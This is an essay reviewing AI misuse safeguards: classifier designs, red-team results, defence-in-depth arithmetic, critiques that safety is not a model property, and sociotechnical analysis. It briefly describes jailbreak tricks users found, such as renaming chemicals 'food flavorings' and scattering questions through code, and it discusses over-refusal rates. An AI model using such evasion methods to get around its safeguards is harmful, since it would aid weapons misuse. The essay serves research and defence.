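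OpenAI also asked people with scientific training outside biology to answer questions about making anthrax or abrin, a plant poison. They averaged 36.9% on anthrax with the safeguarded agent and 37.8% without a chatbot. On abrin, they averaged 50.5% with the agent and 44.7% without a chatbot. These results are mildly reassuring, but the study was designed to detect only large effects, and an hour-long quiz is a poor proxy for months of work. The study also can't separate the effect of the safeguards from the limits of the model.

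These releases are good evidence that technical safeguards can help with the evidence dilemma. The companies didn't have to choose between waiting for proof and withholding the models. They could also reverse the decision fairly easily, whereas repealing a law is usually harder. Anthropic said it might remove the new protections if further tests showed that Claude Opus 4 didn't need them.

### Anthropic's classifiers

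Anthropic's main filters, called Constitutional Classifiers, are models that sort text into harmful and harmless. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company built the first version. Staff wrote a list of rules, the "constitution", which permits topics such as high-school chemistry and restricts others such as purifying certain chemicals. A language model then wrote thousands of example requests and answers, some permitted and some restricted. Other software translated and reworded them or turned them into jailbreaks, and Anthropic trained the classifiers on the results.

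One classifier checks the user's request. Another checks the answer as the model produces it and cuts it off if the text so far looks likely to become harmful. Ordinary users can start reading at once because the second classifier doesn't wait for the complete answer.

The classifiers mainly target universal jailbreaks. Suppose making a weapon takes ten steps, and an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer about each. If the chances are independent, the attacker gets all ten answers only 0.6% of the time. A universal jailbreak removes this protection, because a trick that works on the first step will probably work on the tenth.

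Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype model with safeguards, and about 183 took an active part. They could earn up to $15,000 for a method that got the model to answer all ten of a set of questions about weapons. Software compared each answer with those of a model without safeguards, and an answer counted if it had at least half as much relevant detail. The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task, with a plausible range of 3,242 to 7,417. None of their 113 reports showed the model answering all ten questions.

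The result was impressive, but the prototype was impractical because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website. Sharma and colleagues built a more practical version, this time focused on chemical weapons, and tested it with automated attacks. Jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time when the model's own training was the only defense and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers on. Refusals of ordinary requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the model took 23.7% more computing power. But the thousands of hours of human attacks had tested the strict prototype, so they are weaker evidence about the practical version. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that one of Anthropic's bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find flaws, found a universal jailbreak.

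People also exploited the separation between the two classifiers. They could tell the model to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", so that the answer seemed to be about cooking to a classifier that hadn't seen the request. They could also scatter a question through computer code and ask the model to put it back together. Such tricks can make the model much less useful to an attacker. On difficult science questions, one trick cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74% to 32%, and another cut it to 49%.

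Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, made three changes. First, they had one classifier read the request and the answer together. Next, they added a second classifier that uses less compute to screen every exchange, so that the first had to read only the suspicious ones. Finally, they replaced the second classifier with a "probe", a simple formula that checks for signs of harm in the numbers the guarded model already computes while writing its answer.

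| System | Computing cost of safeguards (older system = 100) | Serious flaws found per million attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then expensive one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier and probe together | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

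In about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, testers found no universal jailbreak and one serious flaw, defined as an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions. The final system adds only about 1% to the cost of running the model.

The reduction in compute is huge, but the improvement in security is less certain. At the old system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce between three and four serious flaws on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The testers' questions and rewards had also changed between tests. Experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the third system in the table, although they needed a lot of effort and automated tools.

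There is better evidence that safeguards can gain from progress in AI. Sharma and colleagues used the same data to train models of five sizes as classifiers, and the larger ones were consistently harder to fool.

### What another layer is worth

The usual argument for defence-in-depth is that an attack has to beat every layer. But according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". A layer's worth depends on whether it fails independently of the others.

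Suppose a system has three layers and each misses 10% of attacks. If getting past one layer makes an attack no more likely to get past the others, the chance of beating all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000. Such small numbers can easily lead to overconfidence. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives a similar example, in which five techniques that each fail 1% of the time all fail together once in ten billion.

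If all three layers share half of their misses, about 50 of every 1,000 attacks get past all of them. That is fifty times as many as when the layers fail independently, although each layer still catches 90% of attacks when tested alone. Each layer also misses another 50 attacks for reasons of its own, but the other layers catch almost all of those.

Adding a fourth layer with the same blind spot leaves the figure at about 1 in 20. Replacing one of the three layers with one that fails just as often but for unrelated reasons lowers it to about 1 in 190. Developers who want more protection should therefore care at least as much about how different their layers are as about how many they have.

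Multiple safeguards can form a single layer. In OpenAI's system, the second monitor checks only what the first one flags, so the system blocks a dangerous text only if it sets off both. If their catch rates of 96% and 83.8% applied to the same texts and were independent, the pair would catch about 80% on each check, which is less than either alone. This arrangement saves computing power, and repeated checks on requests, tools and answers partly make up for the lower catch rate.

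Attackers can also try again. Someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts against a system that lets 1 in 1,000 through has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Closing attackers' accounts is therefore more valuable than it looks, because it limits the number of attempts.

In practice, the layers do seem to complement each other. Sharma and colleagues took a sample of the attacks on their prototype and tested them with different safeguards switched on. About 14% succeeded when the model's own training was the only safeguard, 2% when the request classifier was added, and 0.5% with both classifiers. The answer classifier evidently stopped about three quarters of the attacks that got past the other two safeguards.

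Still, layers built from similar models are likely to share failures. Anthropic guards Claude with classifiers built from Claude models. If a rare language or an odd phrasing hardly appears in the training data, the model may fail to refuse a harmful request written that way, and the classifiers may fail to flag it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes the same problem in software, where one family of models might write a program, defend it and test it, and overlook the same flaw each time. It cites evidence that the errors of different models become more alike as the models become more capable. Better AI may therefore not automatically bring better monitoring, since each layer could improve while the layers grow more similar.

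The probe can reduce this problem. Cunningham and colleagues found that its scores agreed less closely with a classifier's than two classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Pairing it with a small classifier also worked better than pairing two classifiers. This is a little surprising, because the probe learned from labels that another classifier had produced. Apparently it helps to use different evidence, here the model's internal numbers instead of its words, even when the training is similar.

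Layers can also fail together for reasons that have nothing to do with models. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) describes a bomb with four safety mechanisms that fell from an aircraft. The aircraft's break-up made two of them useless and the fall disengaged a third, leaving one. In Anthropic's first red-teaming exercise, a programming error let participants keep receiving text briefly after the classifier had flagged it. In August 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reported a much larger lapse, in which the filters had for 11 months not covered exchanges with the company's contractors.

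### The cost in usefulness

Stronger safeguards tend to make a product worse. Google reports that Deep Think scored 9.9 percentage points below an earlier model at following instructions while staying safe, and that it sometimes refused harmless requests. OpenAI set its monitors to catch as much as possible and accepted that they would block some safe uses. In the difficult test of its second monitor, about a third of the texts it flagged were not dangerous. Removing an ability altogether can hurt the product even more because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, the coding skills that help an attacker are also valuable to paying customers. A developer under commercial pressure therefore has a reason to loosen safeguards like these.

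False refusals have become much less common. Anthropic's prototype filter refused 44% of traffic, and an improved version for the same range of weapons refused about 1.7%. The newest system flagged 0.05% of queries when Anthropic ran it in the background on a month of real traffic. Some of those queries may have been harmful, so the rate of false refusals could be even lower. Most people will never notice a filter like this, and a company gains little by removing it.

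Anthropic's advertised 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, is a bit overstated. The 0.38% represents about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and Anthropic said at the time that the increase was not statistically significant. In the comparison by Cunningham and colleagues, refusals fell by about a third from the older type of system to the newest.

An average over all traffic also doesn't show who gets refused. Most people who ask a chatbot for a recipe or a cover letter will never trigger a safeguard, but a virologist may trigger one several times a day. Sharma and colleagues found that false refusals rose more noticeably for questions about chemistry. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut that model's blocks on biology by about 85% because too many of them had affected legitimate work. It kept the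 restrictions on fields such as virology and toxicology, where the same research can serve medicine or weapons.

Better classifiers help least in fields such as biology, where the risk of a request can depend on who is making it, because even a very accurate filter cannot check who is asking. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development" (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*).

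Anthropic and OpenAI deal with this by exempting some vetted organisations. Anthropic checks that an organisation is legitimate, has basic security and has followed its rules in the past, and it can switch the filters back on if it suspects misuse. OpenAI planned a similar programme for work such as biodefence, which would still block direct help with weapons. It acknowledged that the system's safety would then depend partly on how well participants protected their access.

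## The case that safety is not a property of the model

Companies vet users because the words of a request often don't reveal what someone will do with the answer. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, think this difficulty affects most kinds of misuse, and that developers who try to train it away are working in the wrong place. Their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property* makes the case in roughly four steps:

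1. Whether a piece of text does harm usually depends on who uses it, on whom, and for what.
2. The model usually lacks this information, and an attacker can make sure that it does.
3. A model that must judge requests without the information will refuse innocent ones, answer harmful ones, or both.
4. Defences against misuse therefore belong mainly outside the model, at the places where attackers use what it produces.

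Narayanan and Kapoor think the argument applies less strongly to accidents and biased output. They also exclude cases such as bad medical advice, where studying the model by itself makes sense.

### One email, two senders

Suppose someone asks a model to write a short email telling an employee called Dana that a project form is due at five o'clock and asking her to follow a link. Dana's manager might want this email, but so might a criminal running a phishing scam, in which the link leads to a fake login page that records her password. The two emails could be identical. The harm comes from the page behind the link and from Dana's mistaken belief about who is writing to her, and the model has no access to either.

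Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a model can refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails. This is literally true if phishers and honest users send identical requests, because any rule based on the text then refuses both groups at the same rate. If 1,000 of a million requests for work emails come from phishers, a model that refuses 90% of all requests stops 900 phishing emails and 899,100 honest ones. A more capable model can't improve that ratio, because nothing in the text distinguishes the two groups.

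A propagandist could use a model to produce disinformation even if the model never wrote a false sentence. The model could accurately summarise news stories, and the propagandist could add the misleading context separately. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research in which true but misleading posts did about 50 times as much as false ones to increase vaccine hesitancy. Cheating on homework is a milder example of the same problem, because a model can't distinguish an assignment from a question asked out of curiosity.

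For phishing, Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defence at the recipient's end, where an email scanner can examine the link. Lists of malicious web addresses have also been improving for a couple of decades. They would also change the purpose of red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. They think people can always misuse a model, so testers should instead find out what attackers have newly become able to do, early enough for defenders to prepare. They want outsiders to lead this work. Developers have a reason to avoid it, because building a powerful hacking tool for a test might show that their product is dangerous in a way they can't fix.

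Narayanan and Kapoor admit that defences of this kind place a large burden on the rest of society. For example, now that anyone can generate a realistic photograph, everyone has to be more careful about believing photographs. They think developers should bear some of this burden, but they see no legal tool that would make developers do so.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor made the argument part of a general view of AI. They expect AI to change society as earlier general-purpose technologies did, through gradual adoption and with people still in control. A few months later, they clarified in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

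The 2025 essay breaks the phishing attack into tasks: scanning social media, choosing targets, writing the messages, and using the stolen passwords to exploit accounts. Narayanan and Kapoor say that none of these is malicious in itself, which is hard to accept for the last one. Their main point still holds, because the plan that connects the tasks is in the attacker's own software, and a model can perform one task without receiving the rest.

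Narayanan and Kapoor argue that trying to fix this by giving the model more information about its users would require extensive access to personal data, which would make the system less secure. Under the principle of least privilege, engineers normally give each part of a system only the access it needs, so that a fault or break-in exposes as little as possible. A chatbot that could read all its users' search histories to check their motives would be an attractive target for attackers.

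They also oppose what they call nonproliferation, meaning efforts to limit who can obtain powerful AI, and they count techniques that make a model "forget" dangerous knowledge as part of it. The model that never learned the virus recipe is a difficult case for them, and their reply has little to do with context. They argue that defenders need many of the same abilities as attackers, for instance to find bugs in critical software, and that determined attackers can train their own models. They also argue that a society that relies on dangerous abilities staying rare will be badly prepared when somebody leaks a model's weights. The argument about defenders is persuasive for finding bugs but less so for the virus recipe, which few defenders need from a chatbot.

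The journalist Derek Thompson accepted much of Narayanan and Kapoor's economic argument but thought the risks might justify extraordinary government action, such as stopping companies from selling dangerous models. They replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), conceding that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt a technology, which is a slow process. But they argue that the risk of misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability, and on how well society prepares. Controls on nuclear weapons are at least somewhat enforceable because the weapons need enriched uranium. AI has no such physical bottleneck, they argue, so restrictions would delay widespread access to similar abilities by only a few months.

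Someone can accept that a model often lacks the context to tell whether a request is harmful and still expect AI to change the world very quickly. *AI is not normal technology* rejects the premise that AI is a normal technology but allows that the policy conclusions drawn from it may be correct.

The argument is much weaker when applied to loss of control, because an AI system that itself pursues a harmful goal is dangerous however much it knows about its user. Narayanan and Kapoor expect downstream defences, such as better cyber security, to help here too, alongside human control over important decisions. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disagrees in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, arguing that controlling AI systems without aligning them is not enough. Narayanan (2026) has since qualified the whole view in *What will be left for us to work on?*, saying that it holds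 unless there is some discontinuity, such as AI beginning to improve itself.

Their latest position is also less sweeping about where defences belong. In 2025 they wrote that the "primary" defences must be downstream of models. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) favour a broad portfolio of defences that includes alignment and centres on resilience, now the most neglected part. A company that uses layered safeguards could agree with most of that and disagree only about how much to spend on each defence.

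### Rules for uses instead of models

If the danger depends on the use, it makes sense for the law to regulate the use. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) develop this idea in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*. A hiring program and a credit-scoring program raise similar worries about fairness, so one set of rules can cover both. But a general-purpose model might both screen tenants and write children's stories. These uses share little beyond the model's technical features, such as its size, and size is a poor guide to harm. A limit on computing power could miss a small model that spreads misinformation and catch a large one that simulates the climate.

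Companies can also design around a technical rule. European law on genetically modified crops targeted one method of altering DNA, and some seed producers switched to chemicals or radiation that cause random mutations. The resulting crops may be as risky or riskier, but they fall outside the rule.

Wang and colleagues would still allow rules about the technology itself when rules about uses are impractical, the harm is severe, plausible and traceable to the technology, and the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. One candidate is a requirement that image generators block fake sexual pictures of real people, because the harm is immediate, easy to cause and hard to undo. They also think the threat of catastrophe, including biological weapons, can justify acting before any harm occurs. Their position leaves more room for rules about models than that of Narayanan and Kapoor, although those two also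 make an exception for duties such as transparency.

Supporters of model-centred governance argue that action when a developer trains or releases a model can reduce the risks of many later uses, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies*. Wang and colleagues likewise note that there are only a few such developers, with great influence over everyone who builds on their models. Wang and colleagues would still hold these companies responsible, but they want regulators to look at the whole "risk chain", the sequence of steps from someone's bad intention to the actual harm, and to strengthen whatever already makes those steps difficult.

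### Requests that are dangerous from almost anyone

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that some outputs, such as sexual images of children, are harmful however they are used. They originally included intimate images made without consent, but a reader pointed out that a model can't tell whether the person pictured agreed. They corrected the essay and reclassified these images as a case of missing context. They added that refusing to produce any nude images is still a worthwhile tradeoff, whereas refusing to write any emails is hard to justify.

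This correction is a large concession, because it means that missing context doesn't by itself make refusal useless. A developer can refuse a type of request without knowing whether a particular one is malicious, as long as it judges that refusing everyone does less damage than answering everyone. Refusing all requests for work emails would be absurd. Many developers accept the drawbacks of refusing all requests for nude images, and hardly anyone would lose anything if models refused to give full instructions for producing a dangerous virus. The text of a request is also more informative in some areas than in others. Anthropic's newest classifiers block most attempts to get help with weapons while leaving nearly all ordinary traffic alone, which would be impossible if dangerous requests looked like all the rest.

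The difficult cases are in between. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, describes a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus, which mosquitoes carry and which causes fever and severe pain, to affect how it spreads and evades immunity. Anthropic's systems blocked the request. The text revealed a good deal about the danger, but legitimate scientists write grant applications too. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* quotes Anthropic as saying that it is often difficult to distinguish beneficial from harmful biology. David Stiefel, the biosecurity specialist who wrote that article, thinks this difficulty makes safeguards and monitoring essential. Narayanan and Kapoor would say it shows why safeguards and monitoring will keep making mistakes,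 and both views seem right.

### What the developer knows and the model doesn't

Account monitoring can supply some of the missing context. In the million-email example, account records might show a warning sign, such as hundreds of near-identical messages to strangers, for 90% of the phishing requests and 1% of the honest ones. If the company blocked every request with that sign, it would stop 900 phishing emails and 9,990 honest ones. That is still about eleven honest emails for each phishing one, but without the records the ratio was 999 to one.

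Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that detecting misuse after the fact is a far easier technical problem than building safety into a model, because analysts can take their time, study hundreds of requests together, and sometimes start from an attack that has already happened. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes such a process, in which investigators take leads from the company's own detection tools, intelligence partners and public sources, try to identify who is responsible, and ban the accounts.

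This supports the claim that safety is not a property of the model, but it weakens the argument from that claim to "downstream" defences. The developer controls account monitoring and the choice of users, though both are outside the model. Anthropic at first limited Claude Mythos Preview to a few major technology companies, according to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, and *Five Things* (2026) reports that OpenAI offered a life sciences model only to selected partners.

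But account records can mislead. In one case in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), criminals stole a victim's API key, a code that lets software use a model through a customer's account. They used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations, so the requests during that time did not come from the account's owner. In the biology cases, McPhillips reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, users got around regional blocks and disguised the purpose of their research. A list of the cases a company caught also does not show how many it missed. Narayanan and Kapoor complained in 2024 that developers disclosed too little for anyone to judge how well monitoring worked, and that complaint still partly holds.

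None of this helps with open-weight models. *AI security policy* reaches a conclusion close to theirs without the missing-context argument. It argues that sophisticated users can turn to open models, so it is necessary to limit the effects of misuse downstream.

### When one system runs the whole attack

AI agents can now do much of the work that the 2024 phishing example leaves to somebody else once the model has written the email. Anthropic's report describes a group, which it links to Russian espionage, that mainly targeted Ukrainian and European governments. The group's AI workflows researched and registered web domains, set up the servers, sent the phishing emails and watched for victims who fell for them. People stepped in mainly to refine the instructions.

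An agent like this has much of the context that Narayanan and Kapoor said would be missing. An agent that registers a misleading web address, builds a login page there and then writes to an official has far better evidence of phishing than a model given only the email. Their objection about least privilege is also weaker, because the agent gets this evidence by doing the task, and nobody has to collect private data to judge the user's motives.

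However, having the evidence available was evidently not enough, since the group got a lot of work out of Claude models before Anthropic disrupted the operation. An attacker can also divide the work among several agents, accounts or companies so that each receives only an innocent-looking part, though this takes more effort and loses some of the convenience of using an agent. Agents therefore make the missing-context argument less general than it was in 2024. They also complicate the proposed alternative. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on security products to catch attacks downstream, but the same group had agents check whether such products were detecting its malicious software and rebuild it when they were.

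### What stops a would-be bioterrorist

In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that information about making pathogens was already on the internet, and that the hard parts came afterwards. An attacker has to obtain materials, grow cells in a laboratory without killing them or catching the disease, and spread the pathogen. Most of the attacker's questions would be about ordinary biology, so a model could be sure of not helping only by refusing all bioengineering requests. In 2025 they added that bioterrorism was no more an AI risk than an internet risk, and that existing defences, such as limits on dangerous materials, would also work against attackers who used AI.

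For *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Olvera interviewed biosecurity professionals with decades of hands-on laboratory experience. They said that bioweapons are hard to make and that AI may change this less in the near term than people expect.

The evidence on whether AI helps people acquire bioweapons has shifted, though. *How to solve AI biosecurity* reports that a large research review in December 2024 found no immediate risk from the models available then. By April 2025, OpenAI considered its models close to a high level of risk. In May, Anthropic published trials in which Claude Opus 4 improved people's performance on tasks related to acquiring bioweapons 2.53-fold. OpenAI's later quiz on anthrax and abrin showed no clear benefit from using its agent, but the agent had its safeguards on.

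None of these studies had anyone make a weapon. Narayanan and Kapoor had objected that an earlier OpenAI study measured a few hours of searching for information, when the real question was whether AI could help someone get a laboratory, materials and equipment. The objection still applies to quizzes and planning exercises.

Newer evidence bears on the steps they called hard. Scharfman and Strahle (2026) write in *Biosecurity Strategy* that AI models outperform experts in evaluations of troubleshooting laboratory work. Someone whose cell cultures keep dying needs this kind of help, which is much harder to find online than a published protocol. But passing such an evaluation doesn't show that a model can guide a clumsy beginner through months of work. Newser's *On This AI Front, 'Very Large Potential for Destruction'* (2026) relays the microbiologist David Relman's account of testing a chatbot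 for a large AI company. The chatbot produced a plan for releasing a modified pathogen through a transit system, including tactics that Relman hadn't thought to ask about. This is one expert's account of one test, but it suggests that AI can offer more than a search engine would.

As for materials, Wang and colleagues think the physical barriers probably remain intact, but they describe how AI might weaken them by combining several steps into one, cutting the time and cost of each, or finding ways to make a weapon from uncontrolled materials. The last possibility matters most here because a list of restricted materials doesn't stop an attacker who needs nothing on it. That would undermine the claim that existing defences work equally well with or without AI.

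In their reply to Thompson, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that AI may lower some information barriers, but say that attacks still depend on materials, specialised equipment and know-how that people acquire by practice. They would act on those requirements now, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. They also suggest asking trusted experts to try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help, which would test their position better than another quiz.

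The arguments so far are mostly about novices, who may be the wrong people to worry about. A scientific contributor to the *International AI Safety Report* told Robert Wiblin in an interview that the greater danger comes from "mid-tier" actors. Someone with a little laboratory training can act on good advice, while a complete beginner may not be able to use it and a leading expert may not need it. If this is right, the difficulty of laboratory work is less reassuring than it sounds. The missing context also becomes a bigger problem for developers, because a trained biologist who wants to hurt people can ask much the same questions as one who doesn't, and may work for an organisation that passes the company's checks.

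## The case for treating AI safety as a sociotechnical problem

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is mainly about misuse, but other critics say that engineers who study only the model will also miss the causes of accidents, unfair treatment and lost jobs. Seth Lazar, a philosopher, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, made this argument in *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), a short article in *Science*. They noted that AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from existing products. They called the technical research agenda inadequate and wrote that "only a sociotechnical approach" could truly limit the dangers of advanced AI.

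Lazar sounded more conciliatory that November, when he helped run a workshop at Stanford University for technical safety researchers and people who study fairness and accountability. Valenzuela and Harding (2024) report in *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* that he wanted to combine deep technical work with an equally good understanding of incentives and power.

The case for treating AI safety as a sociotechnical problem can rest on any of three arguments. The causal argument is that accidents come from the way machines, people and organisations interact. The normative argument is that somebody has to decide what counts as safe. The third argument is about scope, because AI can do harm while working exactly as its designers intended. These arguments often appear together, but each needs its own evidence.

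### Accidents in which nothing breaks

The causal argument comes from system safety, a branch of engineering that tries to keep whole systems out of dangerous states. Engineers traditionally estimated how often each part of a machine would fail and then combined the estimates. This works well if accidents start with a broken part. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes several that didn't. A car rental company in Washington State had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. When customers took the cars on ferries, the ferries' movement triggered the device, and nobody could drive the cars ashore. The ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived, although the cars and the ferries had worked as designed.

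Kroll and colleagues give the example of an AI model built to find patients who needed extra care. Its developers used the cost of past treatment as a measure of how ill each patient was. Black patients in the United States spend far less on healthcare than white patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Predicting cost more accurately would not have helped, because the problem was using cost to measure illness.

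Dobbe (2025) argues in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* that the January 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* confuses safety with reliability. Reliability means that a part does what it should, while safety means that the whole system avoids harm. Reliable parts may not be enough to make a system safe, and they are not always necessary. For example, aviation can use weather forecasts safely even though they are often wrong, because pilots receive fresh measurements and train for sudden changes.

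These stories are good evidence that such accidents happen, but weak evidence of how often. Leveson and Thomas chose accidents that suit their point, and even their list suggests that broken parts still matter, since it includes an aircraft whose batteries malfunctioned. The manufacturer had expected one such event in 10 million flight hours, but two occurred within two weeks.

### A calendar agent, step by step

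System safety engineers have a method for finding dangerous interactions before an accident, called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). It has four steps:

1. List the losses that people want to avoid, and the hazards, which are states of the system that would lead to a loss in bad enough circumstances.
2. Draw the control structure: who or what gives instructions to whom, and what feedback comes back.
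3. Look for unsafe control actions, meaning instructions or actions that could create a hazard.
4. Work out why someone or something might take those actions.

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to an AI agent that can read and change calendar events and send emails. In the paper's example, a user enters an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and it clashes with a work meeting. The agent offers to move the meeting, and the user agrees. The agent then emails colleagues about the change and reveals the appointment. Nobody attacked the agent, and its calendar and email tools worked normally.

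Doshi and colleagues start with the people involved and what they value. The user values privacy and the other people at the meeting value timely notice, so a leak of private information and a late message are both losses. The hazards are that private details reach the wrong people and that attendees have an out-of-date schedule.

The control structure might have the employer at the top, since it decides what the agent may do without asking. The user comes next and gives the agent instructions. The agent controls the calendar and the email account. Feedback should travel back up, but there is a gap because the agent asked the user about the new time and not about the wording of the email.

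Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, explain that an action can be unsafe because a controller takes it, fails to take it or takes it at the wrong time. For the action "send an email about the change", this gives at least three cases:

| Unsafe control action | What happens | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| The agent sends an email that includes the reason for the change | Colleagues learn about the clinic | Privacy |
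| The agent sends no email | Bob waits alone at noon | Timely notice |
| The agent sends the email at 12:30 | Bob has already waited half an hour | Timely notice |

The last step is to explain how each case could come about. The agent may have read the whole calendar, including the appointment's title, before writing. It may have given a reason because people usually do when they move a meeting. The user may have assumed the email would contain only the new time. The employer may have turned off approval for emails because staff complained about constant questions. Doshi and colleagues warn that people who get too many such questions stop paying attention to them.

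An engineer can turn all this into requirements. Doshi and colleagues propose that software outside the agent should block any email containing information its recipient should not see, and should require the agent to send every attendee one email after each change. They tested these rules in a mathematical model of the agent, using a program that checks every possible sequence of steps up to a set length. The program quickly found leaks without the rules but none with them, and the agent could still reschedule meetings while following them.

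That is a stronger assurance than a filter that catches most leaks, but it holds only if somebody has labelled the appointment as private. The two requirements can also conflict. If the user must approve a doubtful email and is already at the clinic with her phone off, Bob won't hear about the change in time. Someone who tested only the privacy rule would probably not notice this problem.

The analysis covers the user, her colleagues and her employer, yet most of the fix is software. In a similar case from the handbook, pilots kept breaking the pedals of a flight simulator, although identical pedals didn't break in the real aircraft. The simulator didn't reproduce the slight dip of the nose when an aircraft stops, so the pilots braked too hard for too long. The best solution was to improve the simulator's software rather than retrain the pilots or buy stronger pedals. So the causal argument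 supports looking at the whole system, but it doesn't show that training or regulation will work better than code.

It is also unclear how well STPA works for general-purpose AI. Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison it found all the accident scenarios that older methods found, and more, at lower cost. But they developed the method, so independent tests would be more convincing. Rismani's talk at the Stanford workshop led to a discussion of a more basic problem, which is that STPA assumes analysts know which losses they care about and have some control over the system. That is difficult with a chatbot that people can ask anything. Doshi and colleagues chose an agent with a single job partly for this reason.

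Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron and that simpler systems would often be better where lives are at stake. This is sensible advice for someone designing an insulin pump, but it is less useful for a chatbot that patients already consult about their insulin, because no hospital or manufacturer chose that use or can redesign it.

### Who decides what counts as safe

The first step in STPA is to decide which losses to prevent. This is easy for an aircraft, because nearly everyone agrees that it should not crash. Rismani and colleagues point out that people disagree much more about the harms of AI.

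Even a simple measurement can hide such a choice. Most pulse oximeters, which estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood, are far less accurate on darker skin. Kroll and colleagues write that researchers in earlier studies had judged the error acceptable, and that the US Food and Drug Administration did not issue a formal alert until 2021. Engineers can measure the error, but whether it is acceptable depends partly on which patients it affects.

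Developers make similar choices when they decide how a chatbot should answer questions about abortion or religion. Valenzuela and Harding describe two attempts at pluralistic alignment, which means taking account of conflicting views on such questions.

Google DeepMind's STELA project held focus groups with women, African Americans, Latinos and Southeast Asian Americans. Participants discussed examples of a model's output, and researchers condensed the discussions into rules, which experts then reviewed. The rules differed in important ways from those that developers had written.

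Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked a representative sample of about 1,000 Americans to vote on rules for a model and suggest their own. The two organizations turned the rules with enough support into a "public constitution", then trained one model on it and another on Anthropic's own constitution. The two models performed equally well, and the one trained on the public constitution showed slightly less bias on a standard test.

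Both projects are good evidence that other people would choose different rules from a developer's. They are weaker evidence that different rules change a model's behaviour much, since the measured effect was small. People at the workshop also pointed out that choosing rules by consensus favours majorities. For example, a rule that needs 70% support would pass with 70.4% if every member of a group making up 12% of the population opposed it and 80% of everyone else supported it.

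Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, argued that leaving people out can harm them, not just deny them a benefit. He drew on a mathematical result from his work with Simon Zhuang about systems that optimise only some of the things a person cares about. Under certain assumptions, such a system eventually makes the person much worse off, because it sacrifices whatever it doesn't measure. Hadfield-Menell applied the same reasoning to a group in which each member cares about something different.

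A council might use software to divide 100 hours of staff time between its website and its telephone line, and judge the software only by waiting times on the website. If each extra hour shortens those waits, the software will move all 100 hours to the website, and residents who can't use the internet will lose the phone line they had. This result depends on the two groups' interests being independent, as the workshop audience noted. If telephone staff also heard about faults in the website and got them fixed, cutting their hours could lengthen the online waits, so the software might keep some of those hours.

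A more political criticism is that pluralistic alignment doesn't change who holds power and wealth. The people in Anthropic's sample could vote on what a model should say, but not on whether the company should release it or who should profit from it. Some workshop participants doubted that a private company should run a democratic process. According to a study of the US AI industry cited by Kroll and colleagues, consultations mostly collected commercially useful concerns, usually began late, and rarely included people who were affected by a product but didn't use it.

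Chen and Metcalf give an example of a safety measure that itself relied on unequal power. OpenAI wanted its chatbot to produce less toxic language, so it needed examples for software to learn from. It hired an outsourcing company, whose poorly paid workers in Kenya read and labelled descriptions of sexual abuse and violence so that users would see less of this material.

The criticism is accurate, but it is a reason to claim less for pluralistic alignment, not to abandon it. Although a chatbot's constitution will not set wages in Nairobi, it can still stop a model from treating one company's opinions as everyone's.

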